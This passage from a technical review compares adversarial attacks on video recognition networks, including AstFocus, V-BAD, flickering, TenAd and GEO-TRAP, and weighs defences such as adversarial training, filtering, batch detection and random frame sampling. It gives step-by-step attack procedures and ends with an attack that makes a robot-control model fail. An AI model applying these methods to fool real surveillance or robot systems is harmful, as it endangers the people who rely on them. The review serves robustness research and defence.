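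Both agents receive the same reward when the probability of the strongest wrong label rises relative to that of the true label. Calculating this reward requires the probabilities of the top two labels, although the paper says the attacker needs only the top one. The patch agent gets an extra reward for choosing patches that seem to contain an object, judged by the edges in the picture. The frame agent gets extra rewards for choosing representative frames and for keeping the number of frames close to a set target (10 in the experiments). The paper calls this target an upper bound, but the formula also penalises choosing fewer.

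Wei, Wang and Yan tested the parts separately on C3D, with 20 HMDB51 videos and five repeats:

| Version | Fooling rate | Queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| Regions only | 88.3% | 2,670 | 4.21 |
| Frames only | 93.3% | 2,757 | 4.53 |
| Both, chosen at random | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Both, chosen by the agents | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |

The random version achieved about 70% of the full attack's reduction in queries and 90% of its reduction in MAP, but only half of its gain in fooling rate. Much of the benefit evidently comes from searching a smaller space, whichever frames and regions it contains.

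In the main untargeted tests, with a limit of 15,000 queries, AstFocus had the highest fooling rate, between 90% and 100%, in all twelve combinations of four networks and three datasets. The table shows two of the networks, and the query averages in it include failed attacks.

| Attack | C3D, UCF101 | C3D, HMDB51 | SlowFast, UCF101 | SlowFast, HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD (dense) | 75%, 4,890 | 78%, 4,107 | 77%, 4,089 | 72%, 5,442 |
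| Heuristic | 30%, 14,160 | 42%, 10,534 | 34%, 12,776 | 54%, 9,094 |
| SVA | 42%, 9,507 | 46%, 8,545 | 58%, 8,642 | 56%, 8,977 |
| Wang and colleagues | 68%, 6,568 | 62%, 7,279 | 85%, 4,563 | 84%, 4,495 |
| AstFocus | 90%, 4,224 | 92%, 3,628 | 93%, 1,435 | 96%, 2,295 |

AstFocus used 7% to 65% fewer queries than the next most efficient attack. The other three sparse attacks did much worse, and even the dense V-BAD needed fewer queries than the heuristic attack and SVA in all twelve combinations. Wei, Wang and Yan had to write their own version of the attack by Wang and colleagues, which may have hurt its results. Targeted AstFocus attacks succeeded on 74% to 100% of videos with a limit of 30,000 queries.

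*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) builds on this design. Its agent picks a large block in each frame and then a smaller patch inside it. Once the model mislabels the video, the attack tries to undo its changes, starting with the least sensitive region, and keeps only those needed to fool the model. With added noise, it fooled C3D on every HMDB51 video with an average of 320 queries, while AstFocus fooled it on 92% of them with an average of 3,628. With blur instead of noise, the same task took 8,710 queries.

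The comparison isn't quite fair because Ramesh Babu and colleagues train their agents on other videos beforehand and don't report how many queries that takes, whereas AstFocus's query count includes training its agents. For all three types of change, Ramesh Babu and colleagues' MAP values for C3D on HMDB51 are also identical to those for another network on the same dataset, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

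### Do single-frame rankings miss good combinations?

Haghjooei and Rezghi object that the heuristic attack and SVA evaluate frames without accounting for their combined effect, and that selecting frames itself requires queries.

Their description of the heuristic attack is incomplete. The attack ranks frames individually, but then tests each removal together with all the earlier ones. Suppose two neighbouring frames show the same moment, and the wrong label survives if the attack restores either one but not both. The attack restores the first and keeps the second perturbed, because restoring both would lose the wrong label. It can't go back and try a different order, so it may still miss a better set among the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 frames. The objection applies less to SVA, because its LSTM processes the whole clip and its reward depends on the selected frames as a group.

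None of these papers compares single-frame ranking with a search over combinations of frames while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Wang and colleagues' agent, which reconsiders the remaining frames after each deletion, perturbed about 8 to 12 frames in untargeted attacks, compared with 13 or 14 for the heuristic attack in the same tests. But the heuristic attack perturbed only 2.6 frames in its own tuning test when the perturbation was unbounded, so the bound could explain the difference.

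The evidence for the objection about queries is stronger. The heuristic attack used about 12% of its queries on frame selection when untargeted and almost 40% when targeted, and without the region limit, selection often used more queries than it saved. Wang and colleagues likewise used only around 60% of their untargeted queries on the attack itself. Selection doesn't have to increase the total, though. SVAL chooses frames without querying the model, and the frame agent in AstFocus reduced total queries by 25%, even counting those used to train it.

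In Haghjooei and Rezghi's tests on C3D, two attacks that select frames needed fewer queries than V-BAD, which perturbs every frame. The heuristic attack averaged 5,948 queries on HMDB51 and 53,596 on UCF101, and SVA averaged 3,329 and 4,474, while V-BAD needed 68,584 and 71,481. Haghjooei and Rezghi's dense attack, TenAd, needed only about 22, but it also searches for far fewer numbers, so its low count is little evidence that selecting frames wastes queries.

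It's also hard to tell how sparse the heuristic attack was in those tests. On UCF101 it searched 75,264 values, which corresponds to two frames. But its MAP and MAP* differ by a factor of 16, as they do for V-BAD, which would mean that it perturbed all 16 frames.

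## Dense attacks on video: perturbing every frame

A dense attack on the usual 16-frame clip can change all 602,112 colour values. With full access to the network, an attacker can easily compute the derivative for every value by backpropagation. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) tested the basic version of this attack, which repeatedly moves every value a small step in the direction its derivative indicates. It succeeded on 93% of correctly classified videos across a range of older and newer networks, without changing any value by more than 8 levels out of 255.

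When an attacker has to estimate the derivatives from queries, it helps to have fewer unknowns. A dense attack can do this and still change every pixel in every frame, by describing the whole change with a few numbers, called free variables. For a 16-frame clip, V-BAD uses 1,024 free variables, TenAd 243 and the flickering attack 48.

### V-BAD: image gradients corrected patch by patch

V-BAD's starting point is that an ordinary image classifier, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how to disturb a single frame. In each round, the attack does the following:

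1. Run every frame through an image network. Compute how each colour value should change to move the network's internal features towards those of random noise or, in a targeted attack, those of a video from the target class. Keep only the signs, +1 or −1. These are the "tentative perturbations".
2. Divide each frame into an 8 by 8 grid of patches.
3. Use NES to estimate one weight per patch, which measures how the attacker's loss responds when the whole patch follows its tentative pattern.
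4. Multiply each patch by its weight and add up the results.
5. Move every value one step up or down, according to the sign of the result, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.

If uₘ is the tentative pattern in patch m, with zeros everywhere else, and vₘ is its weight, then the combined direction and the update are

ĝ = Σₘ vₘuₘ and x ← x − α × sign(ĝ),

where α is the step size. Suppose a patch has four values with tentative signs (+, −, −, +). A weight of −0.3 moves the values by (+α, −α, −α, +α), and a weight of 0.02 moves them by (−α, +α, +α, −α). Since the update keeps only the sign, the size of the weight makes no difference. NES in effect makes one yes-or-no decision per patch.

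Jiang and colleagues used clips longer than 16 frames, so they had 2,048 weights for UCF101 and HMDB51 and 4,096 for Kinetics-400. They estimated these from only 48 queries per round. The attack worked even though the estimated direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.0047 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The tentative perturbations alone had a slightly negative similarity to the direction they were meant to approximate, so they pointed away from it. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because image and video models are too different. The harm is limited because a negative weight reverses a patch, which makes a consistently wrong pattern as useful as a correct one.

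They also tried simpler tentative patterns on 20 UCF101 classes:

| Tentative pattern | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| All values in the same direction | 70% | 51,786 |
| Random signs | 95% | 107,499 |
| One image network | 100% | 57,361 |
| Three image networks | 100% | 49,797 |

With the first pattern, each patch can only become lighter or darker as a whole. Its average query count looks low, but it excludes the 30% of attacks that failed. *You Only Query Once* (2021) describes the same trade-off in image attacks: searching a smaller space is faster, but it makes the perturbation more rigid and may lower the success rate.

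With each change limited to 5% of the brightness range (about 13 levels), these were the success rates and average queries on I3D:

| Dataset | Untargeted, single pixels | Untargeted, V-BAD | Targeted, V-BAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 98%, 11,571 | 100%, 3,642 | 98%, 60,687 |
| HMDB51 | 100%, 4,162 | 100%, 1,152 | 96.8%, 34,260 |
| Kinetics-400 | 100%, 3,167 | 100%, 1,012 | 100%, 54,528 |

V-BAD needed about 70% fewer queries than the version that estimates pixels separately. The number of unknowns fell by a much larger factor, so the two did not fall in proportion. The single-pixel version also used 96 queries per estimate, compared with V-BAD's 48, which may explain part of the difference in queries.

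Targeted attacks take longer because V-BAD has to keep the target class as the model's top prediction throughout to read its probability. It therefore starts from a video of the target class and gradually moves it towards the clean clip until every value is within the 5% limit.

### The flickering attack: three numbers per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor introduced a much simpler dense perturbation in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*. It adds the same colour offset, (rₜ, gₜ, bₜ), to every pixel in frame t, and the offset changes from frame to frame. A clip of T frames therefore has 3T free variables at any resolution, or 48 for 16 frames and 270 for the 90-frame clips used with their I3D model.

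The attack is white-box and minimises

λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + ℓ.

The last term, ℓ, measures how far the network is from predicting a wrong label, and falls to zero once a wrong class leads the true one by a chosen margin. After that, only the two penalties, D₁ and D₂, remain, and the perturbation shrinks. D₁ is the mean squared offset. D₂ penalises differences in the offset between successive frames, and sudden changes in those differences, because viewers see them as flicker.

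The results use two related measures. Thickness is the average absolute offset, which equals MAP here because all the pixels in a frame share one offset. Roughness is the average absolute change in the offset from one frame to the next, including the step from the last frame back to the first. For example, the brightness offsets (2, −2, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2) both have a thickness of 2, but the first has a roughness of 4 and the second has 2.

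The table shows untargeted attacks on Kinetics-400, with thickness and roughness given as percentages of the brightness range. R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3 are 18-layer networks that take 16 frames as input.

| One perturbation for | Network | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| A single video | R(2+1)D | 93% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| A whole class | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
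| All videos | I3D | 93% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| All videos | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
| All videos | R(2+1)D | 79% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| All videos | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| All videos, from any starting frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

A perturbation of 48 numbers, made separately for each video, fooled R(2+1)D 93% of the time with an average change of about 6 levels. A single perturbation for all videos has to be much stronger. On I3D, the average change rises from under 3 levels to about 40.

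At that strength, almost any flicker does some damage. Pony and colleagues compared the universal perturbation with random flicker that jumps between the same lowest and highest values:

| Largest offset allowed | I3D, random | I3D, optimised | R3D, random | R3D, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2% | 26.2% | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 58.4% | 36.7% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 93.0% | 54.6% | 90.3% |

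On I3D, optimisation roughly doubles the fooling rate, so strong flicker alone could account for about half of the 93%. It could also account for much of the transfer result. At the 20% limit, a perturbation made for R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 54.6% for random flicker.

### Flicker from a lamp

A uniform offset doesn't have to line up with particular pixels, so changing the light in a room can approximate it. Pony and colleagues tested this by filming a person under a lamp that changed colour. In one example, I3D labelled the action "ironing" before the flicker began, "drawing" during it, and "ironing" again afterwards. Each switch was delayed because the network bases its prediction on the last 90 frames.

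They show the effect both for a perturbation prepared for a similar scene and for a universal one, which they say is visible to people. They give no fooling rate for either, so the demonstration shows that the effect can happen but not how often. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, says that the lamp fools several networks 93% of the time. That figure comes from the digital test on I3D, and the digital attack fooled MC3 only 77.1% of the time. The survey also calls this the only physical attack on action recognition in the then-recent literature.

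Real light only approximates the digital perturbation, because a pale surface near the lamp reflects more of it than a dark one across the room. The attack evidently tolerates some unevenness. For reproducing a perturbation with real light, uniformity within each frame seems to matter more than density. V-BAD is also dense, but it changes neighbouring colour values by different amounts, which would be as hard to reproduce in a room as the scattered pixels of the superpixel attack.

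### TenAd: one pattern for the whole clip

TenAd allows variation within the frame but ties all the frames together. Haghjooei and Rezghi build the perturbation from four vectors, one each for rows, columns, colours and frames:

E[i, j, k, t] = λ × aᵢ × bⱼ × cₖ × dₜ.

The vectors have unit length and together contain the 243 free variables, while λ sets the overall size. This product is called a rank-one tensor. A low-rank perturbation is the sum of a few rank-one tensors, but Haghjooei and Rezghi found that one was enough.

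Take a greyscale clip of two frames with four pixels each, and leave out the scaling to unit length. If a = (1, 2), b = (3, −1) and d = (1, −0.5), the changes are:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, first row | 3 | −1 |
| Frame 1, second row | 6 | −2 |
| Frame 2, first row | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Frame 2, second row | −3 | 1 |

TenAd adds the same pattern to every frame, only stronger, weaker or reversed, so it can't change only a face in one frame and only a hand in the next. If a and b are constant, the perturbation is a flicker of one colour. A sum of three such rank-one tensors can produce any perturbation of the kind that Pony and colleagues use.

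TenAd searches the same way as Opt-attack but adjusts the four vectors instead of a direction for the whole clip. It measures the smallest λ that changes the label, then shifts each vector slightly and measures λ again.

Haghjooei and Rezghi tested it on C3D without a target class. MAP* is the average change within the perturbed frames and regions.

| Attack | HMDB51, fooling rate | HMDB51, MAP* | UCF101, fooling rate | UCF101, MAP* |
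|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenAd | 99.21% | 4.59 | 98.10% | 4.29 |
| V-BAD | 95.00% | 3.72 | 87.00% | 3.53 |
| Heuristic | 99.16% | 7.38 | 97.50% | 6.01 |
| SVA | 96.33% | 9.99 | 86.90% | 10.35 |

TenAd had the highest fooling rate on both datasets, though it barely beat the heuristic attack. Both dense attacks made smaller changes to the areas they perturbed than the sparse attacks did.

The average of 22 queries is harder to accept. One improvement requires five measurements of λ: one for the current vectors and one after shifting each of the four. Even at five queries per measurement, that is 25 queries, more than the whole attack supposedly uses. The starting vectors may have been good enough for most videos with little improvement, but that would be surprising. Haghjooei and Rezghi suggest taking them from a decomposition of the clean video, whose leading vectors describe its broad, smooth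 features. Random flicker limited to 5% of the brightness range fooled other networks on at most 17% of videos, so I would not expect a weak, smooth pattern to fool C3D almost every time with hardly any optimisation.

Another possible explanation, suggested by the running times, is that TenAd's reported query count refers to something larger than a single submission to the model. Assuming the times are in seconds, TenAd took 6.60 seconds for 22 queries on HMDB51, while the heuristic attack took 11.05 seconds for 5,948. TenAd therefore spent about 160 times as long on each query. At the heuristic attack's rate, 6.60 seconds would allow about 3,550 queries, slightly more than the 3,329 that SVA used. The true number could be lower because the decomposition takes some of that time.

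Haghjooei and Rezghi's comparison with V-BAD also looks too favourable to their own method. They count 602,112 parameters for V-BAD, one for every colour value, although it estimates only one weight per patch. They also report about 70,000 queries per video, which is 20 to 60 times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed for untargeted attacks on I3D. C3D may be harder to attack, but a gap that large suggests a problem with their rerun of V-BAD.

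Their claim that TenAd's videos look more like the originals than V-BAD's is based on SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures. On HMDB51, they report 0.391 for TenAd and 0.000076 for V-BAD, but an average change of 3.72 levels can't normally make a picture unrecognisable. In *VCR-Bench*, where perturbations of at most 8 levels are typical, Plinskiy and colleagues report average SSIM values between 0.91 and 0.96. The values for TenAd and V-BAD therefore can't be ordinary SSIM scores.

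### Free variables and changed pixels

Du and colleagues expect sparser attacks to need fewer queries, but the number of free variables can be small even when every pixel changes:

| Attack on a 16-frame clip | Free variables | Pixel positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted dense attack | 602,112 | up to 200,704 |
| One whole frame | 37,632 | up to 12,544 |
| V-BAD | 1,024 per round | up to 200,704 |
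| Black-box superpixel attack on LRCN, UCF101 | about 500 per round | 437 on average |
| TenAd | 243 | up to 200,704 |
| Flickering | 48 | up to 200,704 |

By the error formula for NES, a gradient estimate that takes 1,002 queries for the superpixels in one frame would take 98 for 48 colour offsets. However, Pony and colleagues didn't test their attack without access to gradients.

Unlike a dense attack with a fixed structure, a sparse attack also has to find which pixels to change. Recolouring 200 known pixels means choosing 600 colour values, but there are about 10⁶⁸⁵ ways to pick 200 positions from the clip.

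V-BAD's search in each round is small, but it computes new tentative patterns each time, so its final perturbation can contain far more detail than 1,024 numbers could describe. Haghjooei and Rezghi measured this detail using rank, which counts the independent patterns along each axis. The rank was above 100 out of a possible 112 along both rows and columns for V-BAD, compared with 1 for TenAd.

GEO-TRAP, introduced by Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, allows a more direct comparison between dense and sparse searches. It generates one frame of random noise and gives every frame of the video a shifted and resized copy of it. Each copy needs three numbers, so the usual 16-frame clip has 37,680 free variables (37,632 for the noise and 48 for the copies), almost the same as an attack on a single frame.

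GEO-TRAP had a higher success rate than the heuristic attack in all sixteen comparisons, which covered four networks, two datasets (UCF101 and Jester, a collection of hand gestures), and both untargeted and targeted attacks. It needed fewer queries in six of the eight untargeted comparisons and five of the eight targeted ones, even though it could change each value by at most 10 levels and the heuristic attack had no such limit.

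One of the untargeted exceptions was C3D on UCF101, where the heuristic attack used 5,206 queries and GEO-TRAP used 11,490. But the heuristic attack failed on 29.8% of those videos. If the failed attacks had run to the limit of 60,000 queries, its average would have been at least 17,880. The failed attacks must have stopped early or been left out, although Li and colleagues say that their averages include failures.

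The number of free variables only roughly predicts how many queries an attack needs. When Li and colleagues also let the copies rotate and skew, GEO-TRAP tended to need more queries, although this added only 48 variables to the original 37,680. Putting identical noise on every frame uses slightly fewer variables than GEO-TRAP, but it gave worse gradient estimates.

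## Defences, frame sampling and newer video models

Most of the attacks described so far targeted undefended networks, and many targeted only C3D and LRCN. Sparse attacks also work on newer undefended networks, including a video transformer, which splits a clip into small blocks and lets each block use information from others. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked videos, weakened the l2,1 attack greatly in one study but only slightly in another. Neither study tested the superpixel attack.

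### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on clean videos. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst perturbation the trainer can find:

min over θ of the average of [max over allowed E of loss(F(X + E), y)].

The inner search is itself an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic dense attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. The network then trains on the result. Each attack step needs another pass through the network, which makes training on video slow.

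The strength of the training attack also affects robustness. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, found that the best step size is proportional to the perturbation limit. They also found that training with a smaller limit made the network more robust at test time. One of their methods gradually raises the limit during training.

### Why protection may not carry over between norms

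Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the kinds of perturbation used in training. If the limit is 8 levels per colour value, the training attack can change all 602,112 values in the usual clip, but it can't change any of them by 200 levels. The two kinds of perturbation can still be similar in total size. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an l2 norm of about 6,200, while changing all three colour values of 200 pixels by 200 levels gives about 4,900.

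A network can resist one kind of change and still be vulnerable to the other, as two simple networks show. Each computes its score as a weighted sum of 100 input values. Network A gives every value a weight of 0.1, and network B gives one value a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0.

| | Sum of weights | Score change if every value moves 8 levels | Score change if the most useful value moves 200 levels |
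|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Network B | 2 | 16 | 400 |

Training against dense changes would favour B, because the effect of a dense change depends on the sum of the weights. But the effect of a sparse attack depends only on the largest weights, so B is easier to attack that way. Real networks are more complicated, and only experiments can show whether training against dense changes helps against sparse attacks.

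### Training on dense perturbations, testing with sparse ones

The best evidence comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*. (This is a different group from the one that trained an agent to delete frames.) Their method, VFAT-WS, replaces the repeated attack steps with a single step and makes up for the weaker attack in other ways:

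1. Blur the video to separate its broad shapes from its fine detail.
2. Shift the fine detail by several frames and add it back to the broad shapes. This makes a mildly altered video.
3. Make a more strongly altered one by also mixing in fine detail from other videos.
4. Attack both versions with one gradient step, using a limit of 8 levels.
5. Train the network to classify the videos correctly and to give similar predictions for the mild and strong versions.

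The shifting is meant to make the network rely less on fine detail, where adversarial noise tends to concentrate. Most of the benefit comes from the attack step. Against AutoAttack, a set of strong dense attacks, a convolutional network kept about 1% accuracy with ordinary training, 5% with shifting alone, 20% with single-step adversarial training and 32% with the full method.

Wang and colleagues then tested networks against attacks they hadn't used in training, including three kinds of sparse attack. The table shows accuracy on UCF101, with AutoAttack limited to 16 levels. The frame saliency attack selects important frames, and the salt-and-pepper attack changes scattered pixels.

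| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack | l2,1 attack | Frame saliency | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3D ResNet-18** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 51.10% | 0.77% | 1.65% | 12.53% | 0.22% |
| PGD | 42.53% | 24.51% | 29.56% | 35.82% | 27.36% |
| VFAT-WS | 44.51% | 31.32% | 34.18% | 37.80% | 32.75% |
| **Video Swin Transformer** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 59.89% | 1.98% | 5.39% | 20.66% | 0.66% |
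| PGD | 40.22% | 22.09% | 24.07% | 31.21% | 29.56% |
| VFAT-WS | 61.65% | 37.25% | 42.75% | 36.26% | 41.32% |

Dense training helped against all three sparse attacks. The l2,1 attack removed 97% of the ResNet's accuracy after ordinary training but 23% after VFAT-WS. For the transformer, VFAT-WS reduced the accuracy loss from 91% to 31%. On HMDB51, it reduced the transformer's accuracy loss from 98% to 31%. The transformer's clean accuracy on HMDB51 was 48.04% after VFAT-WS, compared with 49.59% after ordinary training and 18.52% after PGD training.

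The l2,1 result is less surprising because that attack makes small changes to whole frames, much like the attack used in training. The salt-and-pepper result is more informative about changes to scattered pixels, and it suggests that these networks would also be harder to fool with the superpixel attack. However, Wang and colleagues don't state how many pixels their attack changed, and the superpixel attack chooses its pixels by a different rule.

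Some of the robust accuracies are probably too high. On HMDB51, the PGD-trained ResNet classified 15.72% of clean videos correctly, but 24.27% of videos altered by the salt-and-pepper attack. An attacker could always leave a video unchanged, so robust accuracy should be no higher than clean accuracy. The clean accuracies are also low. With ordinary training, the ResNet reached 51% on UCF101, compared with 86% for the C3D model that Du and colleagues attacked.

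VFAT-WS makes adversarial training much faster. Training the ResNet on UCF101 took 40 minutes with VFAT-WS, compared with 102 for PGD and 229 for OUD, a defence that adds a restoration network.

Reducing a network's reliance on fine detail may make it more vulnerable to broad patterns. When Wang and colleagues added noise containing only broad patterns, networks trained with shifted detail at first lost accuracy faster than an ordinary network. A colour flicker across the whole frame contains no fine detail within the frame, so this kind of training might protect less against it.

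### Training on sparse attacks

The group behind DeepSAVA trained networks on its own combination of noise and a slight warp. Mu and colleagues report that this gave more robust classifiers than ordinary PGD training, and Mu (2023), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, gives detailed results. These are for 200 UCF101 test videos, with attacks on the first frame only:

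| Network and training | Clean accuracy | DeepSAVA fooling rate | l2,1 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inception V3** | | | |
| Ordinary | 65.12% | 40.59% | 29.6% |
| PGD | 64.52% | 38.53% | 27.21% |
| Noise and warp | 63.96% | 37.62% | 25.29% |
| **LSTM network** | | | |
| Ordinary | 70.22% | 55.93% | 55.26% |
| PGD | 69.00% | 52.89% | 52.06% |
| Noise and warp | 68.02% | 47.86% | 46.15% |
| **I3D** | | | |
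| Ordinary | 89.1% | 80.2% | 47.2% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 78.5% | 46.2% |
| Noise and warp | 87.5% | 77.3% | 42.3% |

The combined training did best every time, but the gains were small. On I3D, it cut DeepSAVA's fooling rate by 2.9 percentage points, or about six videos if the rate covers all 200. The improvement was clearest on the LSTM network, where both rates fell by eight or nine points.

The tests also leave out the search for the best frame, which made such a large difference on the undefended I3D, so an attacker free to choose the frame might well do better than 77.3% against the defended one. (The undefended rates in the table differ from those in the earlier DeepSAVA tests, even for the first frame, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

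PGD training made far more difference in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 9 points on their ResNet and 20 on their transformer, compared with about one point on Mu's networks. Mu's training attacks may have been too mild to change the networks much.

Mu also tried the simpler approach of generating attacked videos once and adding them to the training set. With 3,000 attacked videos added to 8,000 clean ones, DeepSAVA's fooling rate on the LSTM network was 58.92%, compared with 63.06% when the extra videos were clean. Accuracy fell from 64.36% to 63.42%.

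Unexpectedly, in a video of a girl playing the flute, attacking a frame with no highlighted regions in Inception V3's gradient map changed the prediction more effectively than attacking a frame with highlighted regions. This is only one example, and the mapping tool handled each frame separately, but it adds to the doubts about whether perturbed positions show what a classifier relies on.

### Filtering and flagging sparse changes

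Isolated extreme pixels are easy to remove because they differ sharply from their surroundings. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. Suppose a 3 by 3 window contains 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 103 and one attacked pixel at 255. The median is 101, so the attacked value disappears. A dense attack that changes every pixel by two or three levels would mostly survive the same filter.

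A defender can also replace each pixel with its median over successive frames. If a pixel has the values 100, 255 and 102 in three frames, the median is 102. This works well on a still background, but it can also erase real movement. A defender can instead compare each frame with its neighbours and flag any that doesn't match. As Wang and colleagues explain, the earlier system AdvIT detects attacked frames by their temporal inconsistency but doesn't repair them. A later defence adds repair methods, but its tests cover only black-box attacks. *PAT* trains a detector on artificial perturbations and uses "transition frames" to keep other content in the picture from distracting the detector. Comparing neighbouring frames would be less effective against TenAd, which puts the same pattern in every frame.

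The evidence for these checks depends on the attacks used to test them. An attacker who knows about the median filter can put changed pixels next to each other, since the filter fails once five of the nine values in a window are extreme. The attacker can also make each change smaller and change more pixels, as the image attack ATOS did when its changes were limited. A defence that doesn't stop the attack can still be useful if it forces the attacker to make the perturbation less sparse. A fair test has to include the filter in the attack's search and report how many pixels or frames the attack needs.

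### Detecting attacks from a batch of queries

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests inputs as a batch instead of one at a time. The defender keeps a set of clean examples and compares the batch with it in two ways. The first measures how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch. The second adds a little random noise to each input and measures how much its features change, because attacked inputs often lie close to a boundary between classes.

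To set the threshold, the test shuffles the clean and incoming inputs together many times and recalculates the difference each time. It flags the batch if the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms on clean batches to about 5%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested on l0 attacks and on attacked UCF101 videos, but the figures below are for a dense attack, limited to 4 levels, on small photographs. In the "aware" rows, the attacker also tries to keep the measured difference small.

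| Detector and attacker | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread only, unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature spread only, aware | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Both measures, unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both measures, aware | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The feature spread appears to be a perfect detector only when the attacker does not account for it. The two measures combined are much more robust to attackers who do, particularly with larger batches, because it is hard to hide both signals and still fool the network.

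This detector seems better suited to catching black-box attacks than white-box ones. The superpixel attack sends the model tens of thousands of altered clips, which gives a defender many to test. An attacker with full access to the network can prepare the attack privately and submit a single clip. The detector flagged only 35% of batches of 50 that were 80% clean, so it would probably miss a single attacked clip more often, since the batch would be 98% clean. The test can also flag harmless changes, because it detects differences from the reference set whether or not an attack caused them.

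### A perturbed frame has to reach the model

Most of the attack papers count frames in the short clip given to the network, but an attacker may have to alter the full video before the system selects that clip. Du and colleagues' networks take only 16 of the roughly 180 frames in an average UCF101 video, so changing any of the others has no effect.

Predictable frame sampling helps the attacker. The review *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* describes an attack by Hosseini and colleagues on an online video service that read only the first frame of every second. At 25 frames per second, an attacker could replace every frame the service read by altering 4% of the video. Hosseini and colleagues proposed selecting frames at random, but the review notes that they did not rigorously evaluate this defence.

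Judging by the arithmetic, random frame sampling could work well against attacks on single frames. Suppose a system divides a 180-frame video into 16 equal stretches and reads one random frame from each. An altered frame has a 9% chance of being read. If an attacker alters one frame in each of ten stretches, the system has a 61% chance of reading at least one of them, but almost no chance of reading all ten. To be sure that the system reads an altered frame, the attacker has to alter an entire stretch of about 11 frames, which lasts nearly half a second, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single frame.

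Video-language models, which answer written questions about a video, make it harder to predict which frames will be used. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of these models sample frames evenly, some look for scene changes and others learn which frames to select. An attack that changes only a few frames may therefore work on one model but have no effect on another that doesn't sample them.

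### What shrinking and pooling do to a changed pixel

Shrinking the frames causes a similar problem for attacks that change only a few pixels. When the system resizes UCF101's frames from 320 by 240 pixels to 112 by 112, each new pixel replaces about six original ones. If the system averages those six, raising one of them by 200 levels raises the new pixel by only about 33. The attacker would have to change all six to get the full effect, so an attack on 200 pixels in the network's input could require changing about 1,200 in the original frames. This doesn't affect an attacker who can alter the clip after the system resizes it.

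Inside the network, the effect of a changed value depends on the type of pooling. If the last value in a block of four, (10, 12, 11, 10), increases by 200, the average rises by 50, but the maximum rises from 12 to 210. C3D uses max pooling, which may help explain why a few extreme pixels can affect it so much. Max pooling can also hide a change if another value in the block is still larger.

In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that frame sampling and pooling in video-language models dilute noise spread across a frame before it reaches the part that generates the answer. They expect a compact patch to survive better. By the same reasoning, a few hundred scattered pixels could lose much of their effect in a model that averages heavily, even though each pixel changes a lot.

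### Later networks, a transformer and robot control

The early results extend to some later convolutional networks. Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested their black-box attack, which perturbs small patches in selected frames, on two networks, TSM and TSN. With added noise, it fooled TSM on 88% of HMDB51 videos and 84% of UCF101 videos, and TSN on 94% of both. The later networks were a little harder to fool than C3D, where the rates were 100% on HMDB51 and 96% on UCF101.

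Transformers don't seem inherently resistant to sparse attacks either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the undefended Video Swin Transformer did slightly better than the undefended ResNet under the l2,1 attack on UCF101, but much worse on HMDB51, where its accuracy fell to 0.89%, compared with 10.32% for the ResNet. Salt-and-pepper changes reduced the transformer's accuracy to below 1% on both datasets.

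Sparse attacks can also disrupt models that aren't classifiers. Mu used DeepSAVA on a network that predicts the next frame of a video of moving digits. The search consistently picked the last input frame, and attacking that frame caused much larger errors than attacking the first.

The consequences are more serious when a model controls a machine. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The attacker needs access to the part of the model that processes images, but not to the language model or the part that produces the movements. At each step of the task, the attack does the following:

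1. Process the clean camera image and record its internal features.
2. Use the model's attention map, which shows how much weight it gives each patch of the image, to select the top patches.
3. Change only those patches, by at most 4 levels, so that the features become as different as possible from the clean ones.
4. Pass the altered image to the rest of the model.

The experiments ran in simulation, with four versions of OpenVLA and 500 attempts at each of four sets of tasks. The robot failed 23.5% of the time without an attack and 25.15% of the time with random noise. With six rounds of optimisation, the attack made every attempt fail while changing less than 10% of the patches.

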